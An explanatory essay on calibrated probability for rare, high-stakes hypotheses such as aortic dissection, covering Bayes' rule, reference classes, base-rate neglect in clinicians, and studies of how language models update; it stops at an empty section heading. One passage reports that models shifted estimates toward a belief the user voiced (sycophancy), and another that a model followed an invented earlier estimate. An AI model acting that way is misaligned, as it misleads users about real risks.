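# Calibrated confidence about improbable but consequential hypotheses

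## What a very small probability claims

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the claims turn out to be true. Of the claims to which they give 1%, for example, about 1 in 100 are true. This idea is simple to apply to rain but difficult to apply to hypotheses that are very unlikely and would matter a great deal if true, such as a rare disease behind ordinary symptoms, a catastrophe, or a discovery that overturns accepted results. Many people now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, about such hypotheses, and a model has to choose a number or a wording for its answer.

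A man of 60 writes to a chatbot that his chest has hurt since this morning. The cause is probably something common, perhaps heartburn or a strained muscle, but it could be an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. In *Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection in Emergency Department Patients is Rare*, Alter, Eskin and Allegra (2015) found 782 dissections in 9.5 million visits to 33 emergency departments in New York and New Jersey, about one for every 980 patients with chest pain not caused by injury. Missing a dissection can be fatal. For type A, the more dangerous kind, Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues (2024), in *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome*, put two-month survival at 80% if the hospital recognises the tear and operates, and at 50% if it sends the patient home with the wrong diagnosis.

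If the model's reply leads with dissection, it will alarm about 979 people for every one it helps, but if it leaves dissection out, that one person may stay at home. Chatbots have given both kinds of answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial in which two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbots advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Newer models may do better, but any good answer, from a model or a doctor, has to start from what a figure like 1 in 980 means and what would change it.

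### Bayes' rule in odds form

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War codebreaking paper released decades later, Turing (2015) defined the probability of an event on certain evidence as the proportion of cases in which we can expect it to happen, given that evidence. In his example, if 20% of men live to 70 and we know only that Hitler is a man, the probability that he will live to 70 is 0.2. If we also know he is 52, the probability rises to about 0.5, because about half of men aged 52 reach 70. The group used to calculate the frequency (men, or men aged 52) is the reference class, and the frequency in that group is the base rate.

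Usually there is further evidence about the case at hand. The prior probability is the probability of a hypothesis before one takes a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. For someone who knows nothing else about the case, the prior is simply the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so that a probability of 1 in 5 becomes odds of 1:4. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is then a single multiplication:

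$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a person with the disease tests positive. Specificity is the probability that a person without it tests negative. A positive result is therefore 99% probable in someone with the disease and 1% probable in someone without it, so the likelihood ratio is 99. The prior odds of having the disease are 1:9,999. Multiplying them by 99 gives posterior odds of 99:9,999, or 1:101, which is a probability of 1 in 102, just under 1%.

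Counting people gives the same result. Out of a million people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 without it, 1%, or 9,999, also test positive. So 10,098 people test positive, of whom 99 are ill. People tend to neglect how rare the disease is, an error known as base-rate neglect. In one scenario of a survey by Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, only 11% of surgeons gave a low prior its proper weight against a positive scan.

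The test can still be a good one, since a positive result multiplies anyone's odds of having the disease by 99. This patient's odds started so low that 99 was not enough to make the disease likely. Reaching even odds would take evidence about 10,000 times more probable with the disease than without it. A second positive result would nearly provide that, since 99 × 99 is 9,801, but only if the two results are independent. If a harmless substance in the patient's blood caused a false positive the first time, it will probably cause another, and the second result adds almost nothing.

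The textbook figures for a test can also be wrong for a particular patient. Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, point out that doctors often combine a prior fitted to the individual patient with a sensitivity and specificity averaged over everyone in a study, even though severe disease, for instance, is often easier to detect than mild disease. When the disease is rare, errors in the specificity matter most. If the specificity in the example were 99.9%, the same positive result would mean a probability of about 9%, and at 98% it would mean about 0.5%.

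For the man with chest pain, the available evidence is much weaker. A common blood test, the D-dimer, has a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 56.6%, according to the figures Thokala and colleagues used. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds by only about 2.2, while a negative one multiplies them by about 0.06. Among emergency patients with symptoms that could fit, 0.26% had acute aortic syndrome, the group of conditions that includes dissection. A positive D-dimer raises that probability to only about 0.6%, and a negative one lowers it to roughly 1 in 6,000, so the test is much better at ruling the condition out than at establishing it.

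### Why ratios matter near zero

Probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 differ by only 0.99 percentage points, the same gap as between 50% and 50.99%, but in a million people they correspond to 10,000 cases and 100 cases. They also respond very differently to evidence. The positive test in the example, with its likelihood ratio of 99, raises a prior of 1 in 100 to exactly 50%, but raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 only to about 1%. The same test raises priors of 50% and 50.99% both to 99.0%, to the nearest tenth of a point.

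Working with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Turing and his fellow codebreakers measured evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. Evidence of 10 decibans therefore multiplies the odds by 10, and evidence of 20 decibans multiplies them by 100.

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Log-odds (decibans) | Posterior after one positive test (likelihood ratio 99) |
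|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1:9,999 | −40 | 1% |
| 1 in 980 | 1:979 | −30 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1:99 | −20 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 1:1 | 0 | 99% |

The test provides about 20 decibans of evidence in every row. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes another 20 decibans, but going from 50% to 50.99%, the same increase in percentage points, takes less than 0.2.

This scale does not include zero. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Rounding 1 in 10,000 down to "impossible" is therefore a much bigger step than it looks in percentages, because someone who really assigns zero can no longer learn from evidence that they were wrong.

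### Choosing the reference class

The figure of 1 in 980 depends on whom one counts. Among all visitors to the same emergency departments, Alter and colleagues found one dissection in 12,200. Counting only visitors with chest pain multiplies the base rate by about 12 but adds only 0.09 percentage points. The chest-pain figure is also uncertain. The count of 782 includes dissections without chest pain, about a fifth of the total according to the paper, which makes the estimate too high. But a narrower list of chest-pain diagnoses would have raised it to one in 600 or 700.

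The probability rises further as the group narrows. In the data behind the model of Thokala and colleagues, it is 0.26% for everybody with possible symptoms, 0.61% for patients in whom the doctor had any suspicion of the syndrome, and 2.95% for those whom doctors sent for a scan. The two higher figures already reflect some of the evidence from the doctor's examination, so one must not count that evidence again. If a doctor sent a patient for a scan because his pain was sudden and tearing, one cannot take 2.95% as the prior and then raise it for the same pain.

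In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. One can estimate it from people of Sam's age and sex, or from those who also smoke as he does, and each choice of characteristics gives a different risk. Matching on everything known about Sam does not settle which group to use, because the group shrinks until only Sam is left. This is the reference class problem, and philosophers have not agreed on what it means for the individual. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors gave her an 87% risk of breast cancer because of a gene she carries. He thinks she was right to take the figure as her own risk, so long as she understood that it came from a method of prediction and was not a property of her body. *Does calibration mean what they say it means*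 (2024) is more sceptical, and objects that people who infer an individual's probability from a fact about a group have given no argument for doing so.

A model can be useful without resolving this dispute, as long as it names the group. Somebody can check a figure such as "about 1 in 1,000 people who come to an emergency department with chest pain." "Your risk is 0.1%" gives the same figure but leaves out the group, and the man who wrote to the chatbot may not belong to that group, since he has not gone to an emergency department.

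### Calibration, discrimination and certainty

Höltgen gives calibration a compact form. Write $p_i$ for the probability of each event in a set, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecasts are calibrated on that set if

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

which means that the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. If 980 patients each get a probability of 1 in 980, the forecast is that one of them has a dissection. It contains nothing about which one. The more usual definition, and the one at the top of this section, applies the same test separately to each group of equal forecasts.

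Telling the patients apart requires discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. A doctor who gives every chest-pain patient the base rate may be perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A model can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, imagine dividing by 100 every probability from a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The ranking of the patients and every measure of discrimination stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against the more extensive operation she needs.

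Smaller errors of this kind occur in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart risk. Each ranks a random person who develops heart disease above a random person who does not about 77% of the time, so they discriminate almost equally well. Yet if treatment starts at a predicted risk of 20%, one model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other would select 206 because it overestimates risk. The danger is greater for very small probabilities, since a model can correctly rank a dissection as less likely than heartburn and still be wrong about the dissection's probability by a factor of 100.

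It is coherent to say "I am confident that this is improbable," because how likely a patient is to have a condition is separate from how sure we are of that probability. The American figure of 1 in 12,200 has a 95% confidence interval of 1 in 11,400 to 1 in 13,100, so one can be quite sure that dissection is rare among emergency patients. The 0.26% for acute aortic syndrome is based on 14 cases, and Thokala and colleagues gave it an uncertainty range of roughly 0.14% to 0.42%. The top of that range is three times the bottom, but all of it is well below 1%. A bare "I'm not sure" from a model could mean either that dissection is about as likely as not or that the model has no good estimate of a probability that is certainly low.

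### Diagnoses, catastrophes and discoveries

How much anyone can know about a small probability depends greatly on the kind of hypothesis. Rare diagnoses are the easiest because hospitals count them. Ferarrio and Burns (2026), in *Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection*, found 8.6 dissections per 100,000 visits to an Australian emergency department, about 1 in 11,600 and close to the American figure. In southern Sweden, *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* reports 98 cases of the wider syndrome in 630,275 visits, or 1 in 6,400, including 16 that emergency doctors at first missed. Such counts can be too low because unrecognised cases don't enter the records. Autopsies in Berlin suggest that about half of type A dissections go undetected, according to *Incidence of acute type A aortic dissection in emergency departments*. Including them would double the base rate there, which is a serious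 matter for hospitals but adds only 3 decibans to a prior near −40.

For a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, there may be no comparable cases to count, or so few that the estimate depends on which ones are chosen. Calibration also helps less here. Höltgen argues that when someone makes only a few very high-stakes decisions, it is too much to hope that the probabilities will be calibrated on such a small set, and that more risk aversion may be sensible. Two careful people can then give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 without either making an arithmetic mistake, and they may never learn from experience which was closer.

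For a new finding, the reference class is other claims of the same sort, and the base rate is how often such claims have proved true. Turing considered three messages in an unfamiliar cipher that all have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and asked whether this was a rule of the cipher. He guessed that 1 cipher in 500 fixes two neighbouring letters somewhere after the 10th, that the chance of the place being this one is 1 in 15, and that the chance of the pair being VG is 1 in 676, since there are 676 possible pairs. Multiplied together, these give a prior of about 1 in 5,000,000. If the letters are random, the chance that all three messages have VG in that place is 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. The posterior odds are therefore about 60:1 in favour of the rule. Three messages were enough to make an extremely improbable claim very probable. The prior was mostly guesswork, though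 Turing remarked that a codebreaker's experience is itself a kind of statistics.

He then called his own argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed only two possibilities, a fixed rule or pure chance. The pair might instead be fixed for that day only, or VG might stand for a common pair such as TH in a simple substitution cipher. He wrote that one always had to bear in mind that there might be "other theories not yet suggested". The evidence had made chance very hard to believe, but it could not distinguish the rule from another theory that predicted the same letters. When a scientific result is surprising, the alternative is often a fault in the data or the analysis, and a likelihood ratio against chance alone does not test that explanation.

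## Ignoring the base rate, in people and in language models

Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The log-odds form of the rule makes the word "weight" exact. Suppose that someone's answers follow

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = a \times \log(\text{prior odds}) + b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

Under Bayes' rule, $a$ and $b$ are both 1. A person with $a$ below 1 neglects the base rate, and a person with $a$ equal to 0 answers as if every hypothesis started at even odds. For the disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and the test with a likelihood ratio of 99, the correct probability of disease after a positive result is about 1%. With $a$ at one half, the answer is about 50%, and with $a$ at 0, it is 99%.

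A doctor can also arrive at 50% without ignoring the base rate. One who wrongly thinks that the disease affects 1 person in 100, and applies Bayes' rule correctly, will say 50%. This doctor has the wrong base rate but gives it full weight. Another doctor may have a different reference class in mind, perhaps patients whom a specialist has already examined and referred. If 1 in 100 of those patients has the disease, 50% is correct. Updating too little, which corresponds to a $b$ below 1, is a separate error, and for a rare disease it makes the estimate after a positive test too low. With $b$ at one half, the doctor would put the patient's chance of having the disease at only about 0.1%.

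A single answer is therefore poor evidence that a person ignored the base rate. A researcher has to find out what prior the person started from, or change the base rate and see how much the answer changes.

### Engineers, lawyers and a positive test

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky varied the base rate between two groups of participants. The first group read that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each, and that the five descriptions on the form were drawn at random from those 100. One described Jack, a careful man of 45 who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The second group read the same descriptions but was told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups gave the probability that each man was an engineer.

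This design doesn't require knowing how strongly a taste for puzzles points to engineering. The likelihood ratio for a description is the same in both groups and cancels out, so the second group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the first group's. If the first group gives a 50% probability that the person described is an engineer, the second should give about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%, a ratio of only 1.2 in the odds. This corresponds to an $a$ of roughly 0.12 in the formula above, although the figure is crude because it comes from averages over people and descriptions.

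Participants used the base rate correctly when they had no other information. Asked for the probability that a man they knew nothing about was an engineer, one group answered 30% and the other 70%, matching the base rates they had been given. Kahneman and Tversky also described a man named Dick as 30, married, able and popular with colleagues. They wrote the description to reveal nothing about his profession, but it still led both groups to abandon the base rate and answer 50%.

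Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people ignore base rates because they judge probability by representativeness, meaning how closely a case resembles their picture of the category. They tested this with a sketch of a student called Tom W., an orderly, rather unsociable man with a taste for science fiction. One group ranked nine graduate fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each, and 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them. The two rankings correlated at 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, though a third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. A very informative description could justify that judgment, but the psychology students guessed that predictions from this sort of sketch would be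 right only 23% of the time.

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave a medical version of the problem to 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common reply was 95%.

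*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) classes this as an inverse fallacy, the mistake of reading a likelihood as a posterior. If $D$ is the disease and $+$ a positive result, then

$$P(D \mid +) = P(+ \mid D) \times \frac{P(D)}{P(+)}$$

Anyone who takes $P(+ \mid D)$, which is 100%, as the answer ignores how common the disease is (0.1%) and how common positive results are (about 5.1%). Multiplying the 100% by the ratio of these two frequencies, about 1 in 50, gives the correct answer of about 2%.

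Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary-care practitioners, mostly doctors, nearly the same question, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was again 95%. A practitioner could get this answer by ignoring the base rate, starting from even odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 20, which gives 20:1, or about 95%. A practitioner could also simply mistake the specificity for the answer.

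Morgan and colleagues also asked about a negative result, for which the two routes lead to different answers. A test with 100% sensitivity never misses the disease, so a negative result rules it out at any base rate. Someone who only neglected the base rate would therefore say 0%, but the median answer was 5%. Many of the practitioners had probably confused one conditional probability with another, a mistake that *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* describes as common among medical students too. Whether to call this base-rate neglect is partly a matter of taste, since the confusion also leaves out the base rate. But reminding a doctor who makes this mistake that the disease is rare may not be enough to correct it.

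### Were the participants wrong?

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, distinguished base-rate neglect from the base-rate fallacy, a distinction that later writers often overlook. People neglect a base rate when they ignore it, but this is a fallacy only if they should have used it, which depends on whether the base rate applied. For example, national employment figures are a bad guide to the job of a 50-year-old man at the dean's birthday party, because guests at such parties are not a random sample of the country.

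The experiment with engineers and lawyers had a similar problem. The 30 and the 70 matter only if the descriptions were drawn at random from the 100, but Kahneman and Tversky had written them to fit a stereotype or to fit none. A participant who suspected this would have had a reason to ignore the numbers. Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 97 students in Constance. Half of them read that the sampling was random, as before, and their averages in the two base-rate groups differed by 9.8 percentage points. The other half watched the experimenter fold marked sheets of paper into an urn and drew one themselves, and their averages differed by 17.3 points. (The draw was deceptive, since every sheet in an urn carried the same description.) On a scale where 0 is complete neglect and 1 is Bayes' rule, the first half scored 0.35 and the second 0.63. The estimates for Dick changed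 most, from averages of 60% and 61% among students who read about the sampling to 56% and 73% among those who saw it.

In a second experiment with the same mathematical structure but about soccer, Gigerenzer and colleagues could not distinguish the students' answers from Bayesian ones. This suggests that $a$ is not a constant of the human mind. The surgeons whom Parisien and colleagues surveyed also varied in how they answered eight scenarios. Although 85% of them chose a fully Bayesian answer at least once, nobody did so in all eight, and 42% chose a completely non-Bayesian answer at least once.

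Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage took the argument further in 1995. They proposed that people fail these problems because percentages are an unnatural format, and that they do much better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as one might meet them. In the Harvard question, the counts are the one ill person and the 50 or so healthy people who test positive out of every 1,000. These counts already include the base rate, so there is no separate step at which to forget it. In their experiments, natural frequencies raised the share of correct solutions from about one in six to nearly half. But *Two base rates, two weights* calls the gain "neither universal nor complete", and Weber, Binder and Krauss titled a 2018 paper "Why can only 24% solve Bayesian reasoning problems in natural frequencies". If most people still fail when given the counts, the format cannot be the only cause of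 their errors.

In 1996, Jonathan Koehler made the broader objection that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. He argued that people nearly always give base rates some weight, and that few real problems have a single correct base rate. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems illustrates the second point. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab hits someone at night, and a witness who can identify the colour correctly 80% of the time says it was Green. The textbook answer is a 41% probability that the cab was Green, which assumes that Green and Blue cabs have accidents at the same rate. If Green drivers are reckless and cause half of the accidents, the right answer is 80%, the same answer someone would give if they ignored the base rate completely.

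Koehler's point seems right for cabs and party guests. It applies less to the Harvard doctors, whose question named one group and gave one base rate for it. But it does show that a real consultation is harder to score than a textbook problem, because the doctor has to decide which group the patient belongs to and then know that group's base rate.

### Doctors who have the wrong number

Morgan and colleagues then gave practitioners four ordinary cases without stating any base rate. They report that practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times, both before and after testing, and by more in some cases. One patient was a 45-year-old woman at a routine visit, with no symptoms or risk factors for breast cancer. Her probability of having it was 0.2–0.3%, based on the research literature, but the median estimate was 5%, about 20 times too high. After a positive mammogram,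 the median estimate was 50%, while the evidence supports 3–9%.

The practitioners did use a base rate, but it was the wrong one, which suggests that they were not repeating the Harvard error. A positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of between 13 and 33. With a base rate of 5%, Bayes' rule gives a probability between 41% and 63%, so 50% is a reasonable answer for somebody who believes that base rate.

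Morgan and colleagues checked this by dividing each person's odds after the test by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the person had in effect applied. For urine cultures, the medians were 9.0 for a positive result and 0.1 for a negative one, which match the literature. For the exercise stress test, the median was 21 when it should have been between 2 and 2.7, so practitioners trusted the test far too much. For a negative mammogram, the median was 1.0, so practitioners typically left the odds unchanged when they should have cut them to a quarter or less. In the same survey, then, practitioners didn't know the base rate, trusted one test too much and trusted another too little, but only the question with invented numbers clearly produced answers that left out a known base rate.

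In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul and found the same pattern more clearly. For colorectal cancer in a patient without symptoms, the physicians' median estimate was 5% before a stool test and 40% after a positive one. The evidence-based figures were 0.06% and 0.74%. A positive test therefore multiplied the odds of cancer by about 12.7 in the physicians' estimates, close to the correct factor of about 12.4. Judging by the medians, the physicians interpreted the test result almost correctly but still overestimated the chance of cancer by a factor of more than 50.

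*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, a reply to the survey by Morgan and colleagues, suggests that physicians may state probabilities higher than their actual estimates because they factor in the harm of missing a disease. That probably explains some of the excess, but it doesn't explain the excess for the invented disease, which had no name and no consequences. It is also hard to reconcile with the interviews of 25 intensive-care physicians, including five experts, in *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan*. They overestimated how often a fungal pneumonia occurs among patients with weakened immune systems by a median of 16 percentage points. After they saw the actual data, the excess fell to 2 points, and their overestimate after a positive genetic test disappeared. Their estimates improved because they had learned the base rate, since the harm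 of missing the pneumonia was the same as before.

### GPT-4 and the 553 practitioners

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave the cases from this survey to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and ran each prompt 100 times in October 2023. The results are now several model generations old, but few later tests separate the prior from the update so well.

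| Case | Before the test: evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 | After a positive test: evidence | Practitioners | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 10% | 3% | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary infection | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |
| Invented disease | 0.1% (stated) | – | – | 2% | 95% | 2% |

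The figures for the practitioners and GPT-4 are medians. On the invented disease, where the question stated the base rate, GPT-4 was right almost every time. On breast cancer, its estimate before the test was 1%, about four times too high but closer than the practitioners' estimate. Its estimate after a positive mammogram was 8%, within the range supported by the evidence. This was partly because two errors offset each other, as GPT-4 started too high and then raised its estimate too little. Going from 1% to 8% multiplies the odds by less than 9, but a positive mammogram should multiply them by at least 13.

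In the heart case, GPT-4 made its error at the second step, when it updated on the exercise test. Its estimate of 3% before the test was accurate, but its estimate of 69% afterwards implies a likelihood ratio of about 70, and the test supports at most 2.7. Base-rate neglect would also make the posterior far too high, so a reader couldn't tell from the posterior alone which error had occurred.

In the urinary case, a 65-year-old man had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. He almost certainly had bacteria in his urine without an infection, which some of the practitioners recognised. The question called it a urinary tract infection, and Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4's estimates were based on that label being accurate. If so, the error was in the choice of reference class, since 26% might be a sensible figure for patients with symptoms of infection. GPT-4's average error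 on this case before testing was still smaller than the practitioners' (26 points against 32), but only because its answers varied less.

### Newer tests, and what they measure

Researchers have published many tests of Bayesian reasoning in models since then, but the tests' names don't reliably describe their content. The question headed "base rate neglect" in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) is the Linda problem, in which the respondent reads about an outspoken philosophy graduate and judges whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, so choosing it is a mistake, but the problem includes no base rate and can be solved without one. *CogBias* (2026) puts this error, the conjunction fallacy, in the same category as base-rate neglect. It also cites a 2024 result by Macmillan-Scott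 and Musolesi that GPT-4 shows both about as often as people do. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's nearly perfect record on the invented disease, unless results depend heavily on the problem used.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, used a problem in which the base rate clearly matters. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. They asked GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old models by 2026, to estimate the probability that the man was the doctor. They then told the models that the man, or in other runs the woman, had recently performed surgery, and asked for a new estimate. They also asked the models to estimate what share of male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. They used these figures to calculate what each model's second estimate should have been, and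 both models' estimates were very close.

In at least 99% of the runs, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. That answer makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the surgeon is the doctor whatever the prior. A model that ignored the base rate would have scored just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the models respect, neglect or overuse base rates. The more surprising result is that the models, even more than human participants, condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned from the same base rates the models had used.

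Most other recent tests give every hypothesis the same starting chance, which removes the base rate from the problem. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the simplest task a model sees up to 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then after $t$ flips with $n$ heads the probability of heads is

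$$\frac{1 + n}{2 + t}$$

so 25 heads in 100 flips give 26/102, or 25.5%. The models generally moved in the right direction. The smaller ones stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often ran too far towards 0 or 100%. Both are errors in the weight on the evidence, $b$ in the formula at the start of this section, and the task reveals nothing about $a$. The same holds for *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), where two kinds of sequence each had a 50% prior. GPT-4o did best of the five commercial models, with its implied probabilities off by 18 percentage points on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by 50, no better than having no information about which kind of sequence it was.

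*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that models updated too little on the evidence they saw. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of the number of parameters. After positive evidence for a rare hypothesis, updating too little leaves the estimate too close to the prior, which is nearly the opposite of the Harvard doctors' mistake.

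### An earlier guess is not a base rate

The largest clinical test, reported by Zeng and Zhang (2026) in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, resembles a test of priors. Models used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to estimate, at six-hour intervals, the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Each time, the model saw the patient's current state and its own previous estimate. In one experiment, on the small open model Qwen3-8B, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and replaced the previous estimate with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Going from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. In a second experiment, on drugs to support blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points.

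Whether a 26-point shift is too large or too small depends on what the first number is. If 10% and 90% were true base rates for two groups of patients, Bayes' rule would put the two estimates for a given patient more than 26 points apart, unless the evidence multiplied or divided the odds by about 25 or more. A model that moved by 26 points on weaker evidence would therefore be neglecting the base rate. In the experiment, however, the number was only an earlier guess. A real earlier guess would rest largely on data the model could still see, so counting that data again would add nothing, and the substituted guess was not based on anything. The correct shift was therefore close to zero, and the 26-point shift shows that the model overused an earlier judgement.

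Warning the model that the earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated reduced the pull by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error. The model also responded more to new evidence of strong deterioration, which raised its estimate by 45 points, than to matched evidence of improvement, which lowered it by 26. These results may not generalize, because Zeng and Zhang ran the substitution only on Qwen3-8B, which could barely distinguish patients who would need a ventilator from those who would not, ranking the former higher about 55% of the time. In their broader comparison of eight open models, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, access to the previous estimate increased the average error for every model.

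These figures also don't show whether the models' predictions account for how rare ventilation is. Zeng and Zhang matched every patient who went on to need a ventilator with one who did not, so half of their patients were cases. Only about 3% of the intensive-care stays they screened met the initial criteria for a case. A forecaster who gave the right probability for an ordinary ward would have looked far too optimistic on this sample.

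*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the possible errors. It asks a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and its posterior, then uses the first three to calculate what the posterior should have been. Some models moved too far and some not far enough. They also moved further when the user expressed a belief in the outcome than when an unnamed third party did, a tendency to agree with the user known as sycophancy. The check needs no correct answers, so it is useful for questions that have none. But it tests only whether the estimates are consistent with each other. The Istanbul physicians would have passed it on colorectal cancer if they had stated the test's true accuracy, because their 5% and 40% are consistent even though both are wrong by a large factor.

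### When nobody supplies the base rate

Language models now have little trouble with textbook problems, at least when they can work through the steps in words. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five models made 23 errors in 1,000 answers. One hard item was to calculate the risk that a woman carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, given her three children. The calculation applies Bayes' rule once for each child. For example, if a woman's prior is 1 in 2 and she has three healthy sons, each son halves her odds, because a carrier's son has an even chance of being healthy. Her odds go from 1:1 to 1:8, a probability of 1 in 9. A mistake in these steps is an arithmetic error rather than a failure to consider the prior, which is already written down.

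*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It compares nine OpenAI models, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, with an exact Bayesian solution, and the newer models were no closer to it. However, the comparison uses the probabilities that a model assigns internally to the next word, which are available for OpenAI's newer models only when step-by-step reasoning is switched off. As the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* puts it, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Someone who asks a chatbot about a disease gets a stated probability, often after explicit reasoning, and that can be better or worse than the internal one.

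A user who reports chest pain does not mention that 1 in 980 such patients has an aortic dissection, so the model has to supply that figure. There is less evidence on how well models do this. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark built from large datasets on the US population. In one example, a user with persistent fatigue asks about diabetes. A useful answer depends on how common diabetes is among people like this user, and the models tested in 2025 did not reliably give accurate figures for such frequencies. GPT-4's estimates in 2023 were similarly uneven, good for heart disease but poor for urinary infection.

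Even perfect use of Bayes' rule does not correct a prior that ignores the base rate. When a probability is small, the odds are almost equal to it, so a prior that is 20 times too high gives a posterior nearly 20 times too high, as long as the posterior stays small. To overcome the error, the evidence would have to be strong enough to settle the question, and for most rare diseases a list of symptoms is far too weak.

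To use the right base rate, a model also has to identify the group a question comes from. *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* (Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 150 cases from a radiology journal's weekly quiz more accurately when told that they were quiz cases. This statement contains no medical information, but rare diseases are much more common in a quiz than in a clinic because editors pick interesting cases. A model that has learned from published cases may overestimate the chance of a rare disease in an ordinary patient, if the frequencies in its training text resemble those of the quiz.

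Giving the model a published base rate along with the question should help, as it helped the intensive-care physicians. The source of the number matters, though, because in the ventilator experiment Qwen3-8B's estimates followed a figure that Zeng and Zhang had made up. A user who writes "I'm 90% sure it's my heart" could therefore shift a model's estimate much as a hospital's records would.

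## Measuring calibration when events are rare

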